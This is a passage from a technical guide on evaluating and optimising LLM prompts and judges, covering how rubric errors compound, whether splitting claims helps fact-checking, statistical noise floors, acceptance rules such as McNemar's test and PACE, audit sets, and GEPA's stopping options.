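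(1 − f)^m.

If an answer must pass all ten criteria, and the judge wrongly fails good answers on each criterion 5% of the time, independently of the others, it rejects about 40% of good answers (1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40). With 20 criteria, it rejects about 64%. To reject only 5% of good answers with ten criteria, the judge could wrongly fail them only about 0.5% of the time on each. It rejects fewer good answers if its mistakes tend to fall on the same ones.

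A split therefore has to make the questions much easier to judge. If a broad criterion wrongly fails 10% of good answers and a developer splits it in two, each half must wrongly fail fewer than about 5% for the split to reduce the number of good answers rejected.

In return, the rule is strict with bad answers. Suppose an answer breaks one of the ten criteria and the judge misses this 20% of the time. The answer passes only if the judge also makes no mistake on the other nine, so it passes about 13% of the time.

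Current judges rarely get a whole list right. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, started with answers that met every expert-written criterion, then edited each answer to break exactly one. Llama 3.1 405B flagged only the broken criterion in 34% of cases, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 27%. For comparison, a judge that is right on 90% of criteria, with independent errors, would get a list of ten completely right 35% of the time.

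### When the criteria are averaged

With averaging, one mistaken verdict changes the score only slightly, but easy points can also offset a critical failure. This happened when rubric rewards trained a model to give worse medical answers.

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, derive how errors add up when criteria overlap. If each criterion's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of m criteria has error variance

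σ² × (1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m.

If the errors on m criteria are independent and each has variance σ², the error in their average score has variance σ²/m. Going from 4 to 16 criteria then cuts the variance from 0.25σ² to 0.06σ². If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the same change cuts it only from 0.63σ² to 0.53σ², and no number of criteria can bring it below 0.5σ². Correlated errors are likely when one judge scores every criterion, because a fluent or confident answer may get higher scores than it deserves on all of them.

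The effect on decisions is large. Suppose one criterion alone identifies the better of two answers 69% of the time, and errors are normally distributed.

| Criteria averaged | Better answer chosen, independent errors | Better answer chosen, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 69% |
| 4 | 84% | 74% |
| 16 | 98% | 75% |
| No limit | 100% | 76% |

These figures assume that every criterion is equally informative. If a developer starts with four good, independent criteria and adds four that are unrelated to quality, accuracy falls from 84% to 76%. Adding instead just one criterion that favours the worse answer as strongly as each of the others favours the better one lowers accuracy to 75%.

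*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on rubrics, gives a business example of this dilution. Some criteria correlated with how often customers bought, while others had almost no correlation and weakened the overall score. Judges may agree perfectly about a criterion that doesn't matter, so such a rubric can still look reliable.

### Does splitting claims improve fact-checking?

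Fact-checking is a good test of splitting because people have labelled the claims as true or false, or as supported or unsupported by a document. The usual method splits a claim into sub-claims and accepts the claim only if every sub-claim passes.

*MiniCheck* tested whether splitting a claim into separate facts, usually two to four, helps a model decide whether a document supports the claim. Across ten datasets, splitting raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on supported and unsupported claims) by 0.3 points, to 75.6%, and roughly doubled the cost, from $107 to $212. Among seven smaller specialised models, it raised four scores by up to 1.2 points and lowered three by up to 3.3. The paper recommends against splitting for this kind of check, although separate facts may still be useful for finding the right documents.

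The net effect is small, possibly because stricter checking catches more unsupported claims but also rejects more supported ones. Balanced accuracy gives the two kinds of claim equal weight, so the gain and the loss can cancel out.

Splitting a claim can also introduce errors. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) found that for one splitting method, the original claim supported only 86% of the sub-claims. If those errors were independent, more than a third of claims split into three sub-claims would have at least one that the original did not support. The paper recommends discarding any unsupported sub-claims.

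Sub-claims can lose context too. Tran, Mai and Le (2026), in *CREDENCE*, give the example of a sentence saying that Albert Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and received the Nobel Prize in 1921. A simple split produces "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921", which nobody can check without knowing who "he" is. Asking a language model to repair such faults can create new ones, so their system allows only one attempt. They prove that a repair method based on grammatical rules never increases the number of compound claims, provided the software analysing the grammar makes no mistakes.

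### Matching the size of a claim to the verifier

The best size for a sub-claim may depend on the model that checks it. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, measure size by atomicity:

atomicity = log₂(number of separate facts).

A claim with one fact has an atomicity of 0, a claim with two facts has 1, and a claim with four has 2. An atomicity of −1 means the claim is partly trivial, such as the statement that a book exists.

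Lu and colleagues started with single facts that human annotators had extracted from text written by ChatGPT and PerplexityAI. They merged these into claims with up to 16 facts and also split the single facts into partly trivial pieces. Three small verifier models judged the resulting claims, and each model's confidence was measured as the difference between the probabilities it assigned to "true" and "false". With retrieved documents as evidence, confidence was highest on one-fact claims for Llama 3 8B, two-fact claims for an older 7-billion-parameter Llama, and four-fact claims for a fine-tuned T5 model. Across the experiments, confidence had a correlation of 0.88 with accuracy.

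They then trained a small model to decide whether to split each claim again. Its reward for each split was the change in the verifier's confidence. The table compares this method with the average of four fixed methods, with Llama 3 8B as the verifier and results averaged over three ways of prompting it.

| Source and facts per claim | Confidence, fixed methods | Confidence, trained method | Accuracy, fixed methods | Accuracy, trained method |
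|---|---|---|---|---|
| PerplexityAI, 2 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 34% | 51% |
| PerplexityAI, 4 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 43% | 52% |
| ChatGPT, 2 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 65% | 63% |
| ChatGPT, 4 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 83% | 64% |

Lu and colleagues report that confidence rose in all four cases, but accuracy rose only on the PerplexityAI claims, by about 12 points. On ChatGPT claims with four facts, accuracy fell by almost 20 points. They attribute the difference to the verifier, which they consider too weak for ChatGPT's more complex claims.

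The rule for combining sub-claims may also explain the results. On four-fact claims from ChatGPT, six of the twelve accuracy figures for the fixed methods are exactly 83.5%. On those from PerplexityAI, five of the twelve are exactly 39.2%. This repetition is what we would expect if those methods had rejected every claim, because their accuracy would then equal the share of claims that are false. Simply accepting more claims may therefore have raised the trained method's accuracy on PerplexityAI's claims and lowered it on ChatGPT's, most of which were false. Balanced accuracy would have shown whether the trained method was a better verifier or just a more lenient one.

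Matching claims to verifiers may still be the right idea. Tran and colleagues cite a later system by Magomere and colleagues (2026) that trains the splitter to suit its verifier and improves fact-checking F1 by up to 6.24 points. But Lu and colleagues' results show that a verifier's confidence is a risky target, because a splitting method can raise it without making the verdicts more accurate.

### Sub-claims need their own evidence

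*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) tests whether splitting fails because the sub-claims lack suitable evidence. Its dataset contains 399 complex rumours from Twitter, split into 1,169 sub-claims, and news articles from around the time of each event. Annotators judged each sub-claim and marked the sentences that justified their verdict.

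A language model, Qwen3-14B, then decided whether each whole rumour was true or false. Given the unsplit rumour and all its evidence, it had an average F1 of 0.564 across true and false claims. The table gives the same measure with sub-claims, broken down by the evidence used and by whether the model also received verdicts on the sub-claims.

| Source of sub-claim verdicts | Evidence matched to each sub-claim | All evidence repeated for each |
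|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.627 | 0.587 |
| No verdicts | 0.549 | 0.581 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.596 | 0.434 |

Splitting the rumour was clearly better than leaving it whole only with both matched evidence and human verdicts. Repeating all the evidence and using Qwen's own verdicts was far worse, although the bottom row comes from a smaller test set and varied more between runs.

Akhter and colleagues had neither matched evidence nor verdicts for two other datasets. Splitting the claims reduced F1 from 0.755 to 0.688 on 1,181 claims from several fields, and made no clear difference on 163 claims about COVID-19.

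Even the best result is an upper limit on what splitting can achieve, because the model received human verdicts on the sub-claims. The evidence matched to each sub-claim also came from people who had already decided its verdict. A real system would have to find that evidence and reach those verdicts itself.

Akhter and colleagues also argue that a verifier should mark a doubtful sub-claim as unverified rather than guess, but their evidence for this is limited. A more cautious verifier marked 35% of sub-claims as unverified, compared with Qwen's 16%. With matched evidence, it led to an F1 of 0.584, close to Qwen's 0.596, and the result varied widely between runs.

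### How Recursive Rubric Decomposition splits criteria

Criteria for open-ended answers have no true-or-false labels, so a system needs another way to decide what to split. Shen and colleagues developed Recursive Rubric Decomposition for this purpose. It builds a separate list of criteria for each question in five steps:

1. A language model reads the question and eight sample answers, then proposes criteria. The first list has 7.4 on average.
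2. The system checks each criterion against the samples. If more than two of the eight meet it, the criterion counts as too broad, and the model proposes narrower ones.
3. One filter removes criteria that favour answers from a weak model, Llama 3 8B, over those from GPT-4o. Another removes criteria that overlap or conflict with others on the list.
4. The system repeats the splitting and filtering until the filters have rejected 15 proposals in total. By the third round, the list usually has about 20 criteria.
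5. The system assigns lower weights to criteria whose scores tend to rise and fall together.

The weights in the last step are proportional to Σ^(−1/2)·1, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the criteria's scores and 1 is a vector of ones. Suppose two criteria have a correlation of 0.8 and a third is independent of both. Equal weights would give the correlated pair 67% of the total, while this formula gives them 60%. If the pair were almost exact duplicates, the formula would still give them 59%, although they should count as one criterion and get 50%. The filter for overlap is therefore still needed.

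Shen and colleagues tested the method on two collections of answer pairs. JudgeBench has 350 pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. PPE has about 10,200 pairs with human preferences. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the judge chose the better answer.

| Criteria | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
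| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Written from the question alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Written after seeing sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| Split and filtered, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 68.2 |
| Split and filtered, weights from a model | 72.4 | 72.6 | 63.5 | 69.7 |
| Split and filtered, weights from correlations | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

The complete method raised GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench by 17.7 points, but 11.2 of those came from showing the model sample answers. Splitting and filtering together added between 2.3 and 6.5 points across the four columns of results. The comparison does not separate their effects, so filtering out bad criteria may have mattered more than splitting broad ones. Criteria written from the question alone gave worse results than using no criteria.

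Accuracy also depended heavily on the sample answers, half of which came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model than GPT-4o. When all the samples came from GPT-4o, accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 73.3% to 62.3%. Both answers in each JudgeBench pair came from GPT-4o, so Gemini's samples may have helped by containing correct solutions that GPT-4o had missed.

The results give little guidance on when to stop. With equal weights, accuracy was 68.6% after 5 rejected proposals, 67.4% after 10, 70.0% after 15 and 66.3% after 20. We would expect the last drop if later criteria mostly repeated earlier ones, and accuracy barely changed when the weights took correlations into account. But the drop is only 13 of 350 pairs. Shen and colleagues also report the 15-rejection setting on the benchmark where it performed best, so its score probably includes some luck.

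The criteria also worked as a training reward. Training with them raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on BiGGen Bench, a general test of open-ended answers, from 77.9% to 82.8%. When the reward used criteria written once from sample answers, the model scored 79.2%.

Shen and colleagues acknowledge that splitting criteria too readily can produce ones that reflect quirks of the sample answers, such as their style. This is the same kind of overfitting as adding rules to a prompt to handle single examples, and eight answers is a very small sample.

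### When should a criterion stay whole?

Recursive Rubric Decomposition splits a criterion when many answers meet it, but such a criterion may still contain only one requirement. For example, eight good answers to a medical question may all give a safe dose. "Gives a safe dose" is a single requirement, so splitting it would lead the model to generate finer distinctions that may not matter.

Qian and colleagues instead base the decision on the criterion's content. Their method, ARTS-Hybrid, leaves a criterion whole if it expresses one requirement that a judge can check independently. The method splits a criterion only if the criterion combines several requirements that do not overlap, and judging them separately would give more information. In their example, a pupil must explain how a text relates to both the first chapter and the prologue of a book. The method splits this into two criteria,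 because the pupil could explain one connection and miss the other. It leaves "Identify the author's purpose" whole because that is a single requirement.

When a criterion does need splitting, the method generates several possible splits and discards those that are vague, repetitive or incomplete. It then tests the rest on six answers, two each of strong, medium and weak quality, with two judge models. It chooses the split with the highest value of

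0.25D + 0.30A + 0.45S − λR.

D measures how much the scores differ between answers, and A measures how closely the two judges agree on each verdict. S measures whether both judges separate the answers to a similar degree. R is the highest correlation between any two of the new criteria, and λ is a small penalty of 0.05 or 0.10. The test on answers is used to choose between splits, but the decision to split at all depends on a model's reading of the wording.

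Both checks are necessary in principle. In a preliminary experiment, Qian and colleagues chose revisions to criteria only by how they behaved on the six answers, and 18% of the chosen revisions did not fit the task. When they checked the meaning first, all the chosen revisions fit. Judges were 49.9% accurate on 750 answer pairs with both checks and 48.1% accurate with the original criteria, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

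They also found that the broad criterion remains useful after a split. The judge identified the broken criteria correctly more often in all six tests, by 0.5 to 4.3 points, when it saw the broader headings above each narrow criterion. Using the headings to skip whole groups of criteria made results worse, because one wrong decision about a heading caused the judge to miss every fault under it. Part of the benefit may not come from the headings' meaning, since replacing them with unrelated ones lowered accuracy by at most 2 points and in one case raised it slightly.

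Weighting by correlations did not consistently improve accuracy in Qian and colleagues' experiments. Compared with importance weights from a model, and with the same criteria and verdicts, it lowered accuracy from 73.2% to 72.2% with one judge and raised it from 73.0% to 73.3% with another. This conflicts less with Shen and colleagues' results than it seems, because the advantage over such weights in their earlier experiments was only about 1 point.

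In the main tests, ARTS-Hybrid was more accurate than a judge without criteria on all six benchmarks, by 1.2 to 10.1 points. In a follow-up test on four benchmarks, removing the check on meaning lowered its accuracy on all four, by 1.5 to 14 points. Removing the test on sample answers lowered it by 0.6 to 6.2 points on three and raised it by 0.5 on the fourth. The evidence is stronger for checking that a criterion makes sense than for fine-tuning it on six answers. Qian and colleagues did not compare ARTS-Hybrid with the complete Recursive Rubric Decomposition method, so it is not clear which rule for splitting is better.

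Some judgements may not suit criteria at all. Chen and colleagues describe a test on legal work in which rubric scores had a correlation of only 0.15 with the true ranking of the answers, while comparing whole answers in pairs gave 0.91. A legal argument can meet every item on a checklist and still be weak because its parts don't fit together, and splitting the checklist further would not capture that.

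## How can one tell that the next improvement is only noise?

A measured gain is credible only if it is larger than the differences the same evaluation produces when nothing has improved. A developer can measure those differences before starting the optimisation loop. The selection set often turns out to be too small to detect gains of the size the loop is meant to produce.

### Measuring the noise floor

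The noise floor is the smallest difference in evaluation results that a developer can distinguish from chance. A developer can start measuring it by scoring the unchanged artifact several times on the same examples and counting how many results change.

Hu and Tang repeatedly scored the same one-sentence prompts. At most 1.5% of the results changed on TREC and Banking77, but up to 9.8% changed on GSM8K, where accuracy ranged from 61.0% to 64.3%. The model always chose its most probable next word, so deliberate randomness was not the cause. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) traced most of this variation to servers that process many requests together. They gave an unchanged model the same 200 mathematics problems twice, and 16 verdicts changed with 64 requests running at once, compared with four when requests ran one at a time.

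If 9.8% of results change by chance, the standard error of a difference on 24 examples is √(0.098/24), or about 6 points. An unchanged prompt could therefore appear to gain 8 points, or two examples.

This floor is a minimum, because it leaves out the luck of which examples are in the set. To include that luck, the developer scores a few rewrites against the incumbent and calculates v, the variance per example, which is close to the share of results that differ. The number of examples needed to detect a gain of δ is then

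n = 7.84 × v / δ².

The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 limits the chance of mistaking luck for a difference in either direction to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of size δ.

| Variance per example (v) | Examples for a 10-point gain | 5-point gain | 2-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 78 | 314 | 1,960 |
| 0.20 | 157 | 627 | 3,920 |

The figure of 78 is rough, because with v at 0.10 a 10-point gain requires almost every changed answer to be an improvement. Solving the formula for the gain gives the smallest gain that a set can reliably detect. With v at 0.10, that is about 18 points for 24 examples and 5 points for 300. GEPA's *Frequently Asked Questions* recommends using 20% of the data for selection when there are more than 200 examples. With 300 examples, the selection set would have 60, enough to reliably detect a gain of about 11 points.

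The formula also assumes a single candidate, chosen before anyone sees its score. If a developer tests four candidates and divides the 5% error rate among them, the number of examples needed rises from 314 to about 446. For 80 candidates, four in each of 20 rounds, it rises to about 730. This correction is still incomplete when earlier scores influence later candidates.

### Stricter rules for accepting a change

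Most loops accept any measured gain, a rule called greedy acceptance. The alternatives require stronger evidence, and each offers a different guarantee.

McNemar's test uses only the examples on which the incumbent and the candidate get different results. If the two are equally good, each of these examples is equally likely to favour either one. The candidate passes at the 5% level with five wins and no losses, which would happen by chance 3.1% of the time, but not with four wins and no losses, which would happen 6.3% of the time. For one candidate fixed in advance and tested on fresh examples, the test accepts a worthless change at most 5% of the time.

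Select-then-confirm splits the selection set in two. The loop picks the best candidate on one half and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other. The second half did not influence the choice, so it gives an unbiased estimate of the candidate's performance the first time the loop uses it. This is a weak test, though, because a candidate that is no better than the incumbent can still pass almost half the time.

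The Bayes gate, the selection model's threshold rule, accepts a candidate only if its expected true gain is positive. It is the best rule for a single round if a pilot run has correctly measured how good proposals usually are and how much they vary.

PACE lets a loop check the evidence after every example and stop as soon as it is strong enough (the method shares only its name with the one in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's study of agent teams). *PACE: Anytime-Valid Acceptance Tests for Self-Evolving Agents* (Shawn, 2026) describes the test as a betting game that starts with a wealth of 1. On each example where the results differ, the test bets half its wealth on the candidate, so a win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The loop accepts the candidate when the wealth reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the 5% error rate. Seven straight wins give 17.1 and eight give 25.6, so a candidate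 with no losses needs eight wins. With one loss it needs ten, and with five losses sixteen.

If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bets are at best fair, and the expected wealth never rises above 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most one in 20, however often the loop checks. McNemar's test does not give this protection if someone checks repeatedly and stops at the first favourable result.

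The fixed bet makes small gains hard to accept. Over many examples, the wealth grows only if the candidate wins more than about 63% of the examples that differ. If 15% of results differ, that is a gain of roughly 4 points. Below that, the wealth tends to shrink, and even a real improvement passes only with an early lucky streak. Shawn suggests using more examples when gains are small, but that does not solve the problem unless the bet is also smaller. A bet of one fifth would lower the required share to 55%, but a candidate would then need 17 straight wins to pass instead of eight.

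PACE's guarantee also applies to each candidate separately, so a loop that tests 80 worthless candidates would accept up to four of them on average. Hu and Tang point out that picking the best of several candidates before the test, or reusing the examples between rounds, invalidates the guarantee for both PACE and McNemar's test.

### When does a strict rule help?

Shawn tested PACE on Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters, using 40 examples to select changes and 120 others to check each accepted change. In one experiment, Shawn planted a harmful instruction in the starting prompt, so that removing it would produce a large known gain. On GSM8K, greedy loops accepted three or more changes per run, and 30% to 42% of those changes brought no improvement on the 120 check questions. PACE accepted one change per run, and it was always the real improvement.

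The two rules differed less in final accuracy. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both gained 57 points. With the 3-billion-parameter model, PACE gained 74 points and greedy acceptance gained 54, but the greedy results varied so much over five runs that the difference could be chance. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of examples did as well as PACE. PACE's practical advantage was that it stopped early, using about 18% fewer evaluations than greedy acceptance.

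A planted gain this large favours any strict rule, because even a demanding test can detect it. With a milder harmful instruction, greedy acceptance gained 18 points and PACE gained 14.

In another experiment, answers were sampled randomly and no large gain was available. Greedy loops accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of those changes showed no improvement on the check questions. PACE accepted fewer than one change per run. Greedy acceptance lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 4.9 points but had no average effect on the largest model. With v at 0.10, the standard error on the 120 check questions is about 3 points, so some of the changes that showed no improvement may have helped slightly.

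These results suggest that strict acceptance prevents pointless changes when there is little to gain. They provide less evidence on whether strict acceptance leads to a better final prompt when real gains of ordinary size are available.

### Why the strict rules did not beat greedy acceptance

In their pre-registered study, Hu and Tang compared complete runs, with eight seeds for each combination of rule, model and task. The table gives the average held-out gain in percentage points.

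| Model and task | Selection examples | Greedy | McNemar | Select-then-confirm | Bayes gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 16 | 13.7 | 6.3 | 15.8 | 12.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 16 | 14.0 | 1.8 | 7.6 | 11.5 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 16 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −2.3 | 0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 16 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 | −4.3 |
| 1.5B, TREC | 64 | 18.5 | 14.6 | 17.7 | 20.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 64 | 19.8 | 13.6 | 15.9 | 15.8 |
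| 1.5B, Banking77 | 64 | 0.0 | −0.2 | −1.1 | −1.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 64 | −1.1 | 2.7 | 1.9 | −1.9 |

No rule was reliably better than greedy acceptance. With 16 examples, the Bayes gate finished an average of 2.1 points behind greedy acceptance (95% confidence interval from 4.3 behind to 0.1 ahead). Select-then-confirm finished 1.6 points behind, a difference that could be due to chance.

These runs did not include the published version of PACE. In smaller exploratory runs with three seeds, Hu and Tang used a related betting test that adjusts its bet. With 16 examples, the test never accepted a change, which avoided a loss on Banking77 but missed the whole gain on TREC. With 64 examples on TREC, it gained less than greedy acceptance in both main settings.

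The same rules had looked useful for single decisions on fresh examples. With 16 examples, the average greedy decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points, while the Bayes gate raised it by 0.28 and PACE by 0.02. But the Bayes gate was no better at picking good changes, since about 59% of those it accepted were harmful, compared with 58% for greedy acceptance. It did better because it accepted a change in only 8% of decisions, while greedy acceptance did so in 44%.

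A rule that accepts fewer changes can end a run with a worse prompt. On TREC, most first rewrites of the one-sentence prompt were real improvements, so rejecting them leaves the loop near its starting point. With 16 examples, McNemar's test accepted three changes in 32 runs, while greedy acceptance accepted 69.

Hu and Tang also suggest that lock-in already makes greedy loops less likely to accept changes when they reuse a selection set, so an extra threshold may add little protection. A single decision on fresh examples involves no incumbent whose score is high by luck, which could explain why the rules helped there. The Bayes gate may also have been poorly calibrated. Its worst result was on GSM8K, where it estimated the usual quality of proposals from one pilot run.

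All these runs began with a weak prompt. A strict acceptance rule should do less harm when the starting prompt is already good and few rewrites help, but Hu and Tang used only greedy acceptance in their experiments with strong starting prompts, so they did not test this. For a developer deciding whether to stop, checking prompts on examples the loop has not used is better tested than a stricter acceptance rule.

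### What an audit set can settle

An audit set is a group of examples that the loop never uses for feedback or selection. Hu and Tang, for example, used a set of 64 to score only the starting and current prompts. How much an audit set helps depends on how accurate the loop's own score is. The table gives the typical error of each estimate in percentage points.

| Estimate of the gain | Extra evaluations | Typical error, 16 selection examples | 64 | 256 |
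|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop's own score | 0 | 15.5 | 9.0 | 4.7 |
| Loop's own score, corrected for luck | 0 | 10.7 | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| 16 audit examples | 32 | 10.7 | 11.9 | 12.3 |
| 64 audit examples | 128 | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| 128 audit examples | 256 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 5.1 |

The correction in the second row uses the loop's own records to estimate how much of each winner's lead over the other candidates was real. It removed most of the average bias, but with 16 selection examples it could still be off by 6 to 8 points for a particular model and task. An audit has no such bias, but a small one is imprecise. An audit of 64 examples was therefore less accurate than the loop's own score on 256 selection examples, even though that score was still 1.8 points too high on average.

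With an error of 5.7 points, a 95% interval extends about 11 points on either side of the measured gain, which is too wide to confirm a small gain. The audit also cannot show whether the latest rounds helped, because most of the total gain may have come from the first rewrite. A developer can check this by scoring an intermediate version on the same examples, but with v at 0.10, 64 examples are enough to reliably detect only differences of at least 11 points between two versions.

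Repeated use spoils the audit set, because the developer starts choosing versions by their scores on it. Suppose ten versions are equally good and each audit score has an independent error of 5.7 points. The best of the ten scores will be about 9 points too high on average. Real versions share many answers, so the bias would be smaller, but it grows with every version the developer compares. Continuing until the audit gives a good result has the same effect. A developer who acts on an audit and keeps optimising needs new examples for the next audit.

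### Running the pipeline with nothing to find

A measured null is the result an evaluation gives when no improvement has occurred. Xu and colleagues measured one for self-training, which updates a model's weights using its own answers. They ran the same evaluations on Qwen3-8B without self-training as on the self-trained models, and calculated the same statistics.

One statistic in current use counts the problems that a model never solved in 128 attempts before training but solved at least once in 128 attempts afterwards. When the untrained model was simply run again, it solved 7 of 25 competition problems it had previously failed, each only once and by luck.

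Requiring two correct answers did not eliminate false gains. Across 110 ordered pairs drawn from eleven evaluations of the untrained model, this stricter rule still counted 5.8% of the unsolved problems as gains. One self-training method's lower score of 4.8% had looked like a small success because the original comparison showed no gains under the same rule.

A null measured once is itself a noisy score. Estimates from four evaluations ranged from 2.2% to 9.8%, and it took nine evaluations to stay within 2 points of the full estimate. The control also needs as many measurements as the real experiment. In a count of problems that a model stopped solving, the null rose from 5 to 8 when the untrained model had four checkpoints, like the trained ones, instead of two.

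Xu and colleagues then replaced the threshold with a test for each problem. They pooled the eleven untrained evaluations, which gave 1,408 attempts per problem, and tested whether each trained model did significantly better on each problem, correcting for the number of problems. When they held out each untrained evaluation in turn and treated it as a trained model, the test found no gains. It detected gains on 33 to 37 of the 60 problems when the model learned from a stronger model's answers. Self-training on majority votes produced 19 gains in one run and only 4 in each of two others, so a single run would have been misleading about that method.

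The equivalent for a prompt loop would keep the same number of rounds, candidates and examples, but replace the proposals with rewordings that should make no difference. The resulting gain is the loop's null. Resubmitting the identical prompt is simpler, but it measures only the inconsistency of the model and the judge, and it can't measure even that if the software reuses stored scores. GEPA's *optimize* function has an option to do this, which is off by default.

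Controls for noise are still rare. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) examined 90 studies of self-improving systems and found that 17 included a null control, such as shuffled feedback or random acceptance. It also found that 17 used an acceptance rule that accounted for noise and 20 repeated the full loop.

### A fourth set for choosing the final prompt

GEPA uses one selection set to decide which prompts to develop further and which to return. The blog post *GEPA is Better Than You Think* proposes making the final choice on a fourth set, separate from those for feedback, selection and testing. Whenever a prompt gets the highest selection score so far, the program also scores it on the fourth set. When the search ends, the program returns the prompt that scored best on that set. Like the selector agent for the clinical prompts, this method chooses among saved versions afterwards,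 but it uses examples that did not guide the search.

The idea came from a run in which accuracy on the selection set rose from about 48% to almost 80% but test accuracy did not change. A fuller experiment used GPT-5 mini on competition mathematics problems: 45 for feedback, 45 for selection, 30 in the fourth set and 30 for the test. The prompt GEPA would usually choose solved an average of 22.2 of the 30 test problems over five attempts, and the prompt chosen on the fourth set solved 23.4.

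That difference of 4 points is well within the noise for 30 problems, and it depended on how the program broke a tie. Two prompts tied for the best score on the fourth set, and the program chose the earlier one, which scored 87% in a single pass through the test. The other scored 77%, the same as GEPA's usual choice.

The post also reports that test scores had a correlation of 0.81 with scores on the fourth set and 0.16 with scores on the selection set. Both figures come from only seven prompts, so a 95% interval for the lower one runs from about −0.7 to 0.8. Each of the seven had also had the highest score on the selection set at some point, which narrows the range of their selection scores and weakens any correlation with test scores.

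Adding the 30 examples to the selection set instead did not help in one further run. The two prompts tested from that run solved 21.0 and 21.4 problems, and the starting prompt solved 21.0. The run was a new search with different candidates, so its result does not isolate the effect of the final choice.

The argument for a fourth set is stronger than this evidence. Zhang and colleagues found that choosing among a few finished prompts on fresh examples is much less biased than searching over many rounds. But the winning score on the fourth set is still the highest of several, which biases it upward, so the developer needs other examples to measure the gain.

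### What GEPA's stopping options detect

GEPA will not start without a limit on evaluations or another stopping option. None of the options described in GEPA's *Stop conditions* separates real improvement from luck.

| Option | Stops the loop when | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on evaluations, proposals or stored candidates | The count reaches the limit | Spending |
| Timeout | The time runs out | Elapsed time |
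| No improvement | The best score has not risen for a set number of rounds | A gap between record scores |
| Score threshold | The best selection score reaches a target | A high score, real or inflated |
| File or signal | Someone creates a file or interrupts the program | A person's decision |

A developer can combine these options so that the loop stops when any one applies, or only when all do. DSPy's budget presets also limit spending.

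The no-improvement option comes closest to testing whether another round is worthwhile. But new best scores become rarer as the loop tries more candidates, even when all candidates are equally good. When the rule stops the loop therefore depends heavily on how many candidates have already been tried, and lucky scores can keep the loop running until then. A score threshold can instead stop the loop too early. If 64 prompts are each 70% accurate and are scored on 24 examples, the best score would be around 90%, high enough to reach a target that none of the prompts truly meets.

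Ax, a library for tuning experiments, compares recent improvement with the spread of all scores so far. By default, the search continues if the improvement is at least a tenth of the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the scores. If the candidates differ only through noise, this threshold is about 0.13 standard errors, so noise alone can easily keep the search going.

GEPA's acceptance rule is too weak to serve as a stopping rule. According to GEPA's *Acceptance Criterion*, a rewritten prompt passes the first check if it raises the total score on its minibatch, which has three examples by default. If 15% of results differ between versions, a worthless rewrite passes about 18% of the time and one with a real gain of 5 points about 24%. Both would pass more often in practice, because the reflection model wrote the new prompt in response to those same examples. The check saves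 evaluations by discarding obvious failures, but it barely distinguishes a modest improvement from none. Developers can supply their own rule, such as a paired test, but three wins out of three would happen by chance one time in eight, and McNemar's test needs at least five examples to reach the 5% level.

A developer may also continue for no reason because of GEPA's frontier score, which counts the best result that any prompt achieved on each selection example. Luck alone can produce a large gap between this score and the best single prompt's score. If three prompts each solve a random 70% of the examples, for instance, the frontier score will be about 97%. GEPA interprets such a gap as a sign of different strategies that a longer run could merge.

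GEPA accepts custom stopping functions, so a developer could write one that checks scores on an audit set. It should run this check only at a few planned points, because checking after every round would turn the audit set into another selection set.

### Deciding whether to stop

The following order puts the cheapest checks first and saves the untouched examples for the decision itself.

1. Decide on the smallest gain that would justify the cost of more rounds, and set aside audit examples before the loop starts.
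2. Score the unchanged artifact several times. If its score varies by more than the smallest worthwhile gain, run each example more often or fix the judge before optimising anything.
3. Score a few rewrites to estimate v, and use n = 7.84v/δ² to find how many examples that gain requires. If the selection set is much smaller, treat its scores as a guide for the search and not as a measure of progress.
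4. Run the loop to a fixed budget and save every version it accepts. Greedy acceptance is reasonable when the starting prompt is weak. With a strong one, a stricter rule is worth trying, although its benefit there is unproven.
5. At the end of the budget, score the starting version, a version from about halfway and the current version on the audit set. Calculate a 95% interval for the gain since the halfway version, which is the measured gain plus or minus 1.96 × √(v/n), where n is now the number of audit examples.
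6. Continue if the whole interval is above zero and the likely gain is worth the cost. Stop if the whole interval is below the smallest worthwhile gain. Otherwise the audit has not settled the question, and the next step is to collect more examples, not to run more rounds. If no more are available, stop, because nobody could tell whether another round had helped.
7. Before continuing, replace the audit examples and set a new budget.

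This procedure relies on the results of recent rounds to predict whether further rounds will help. A new model, more informative feedback or a different kind of edit can make further gains possible even after a long plateau, so any of these is a good reason to start again from the second step.

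## How can one find the point where another split adds only noise?

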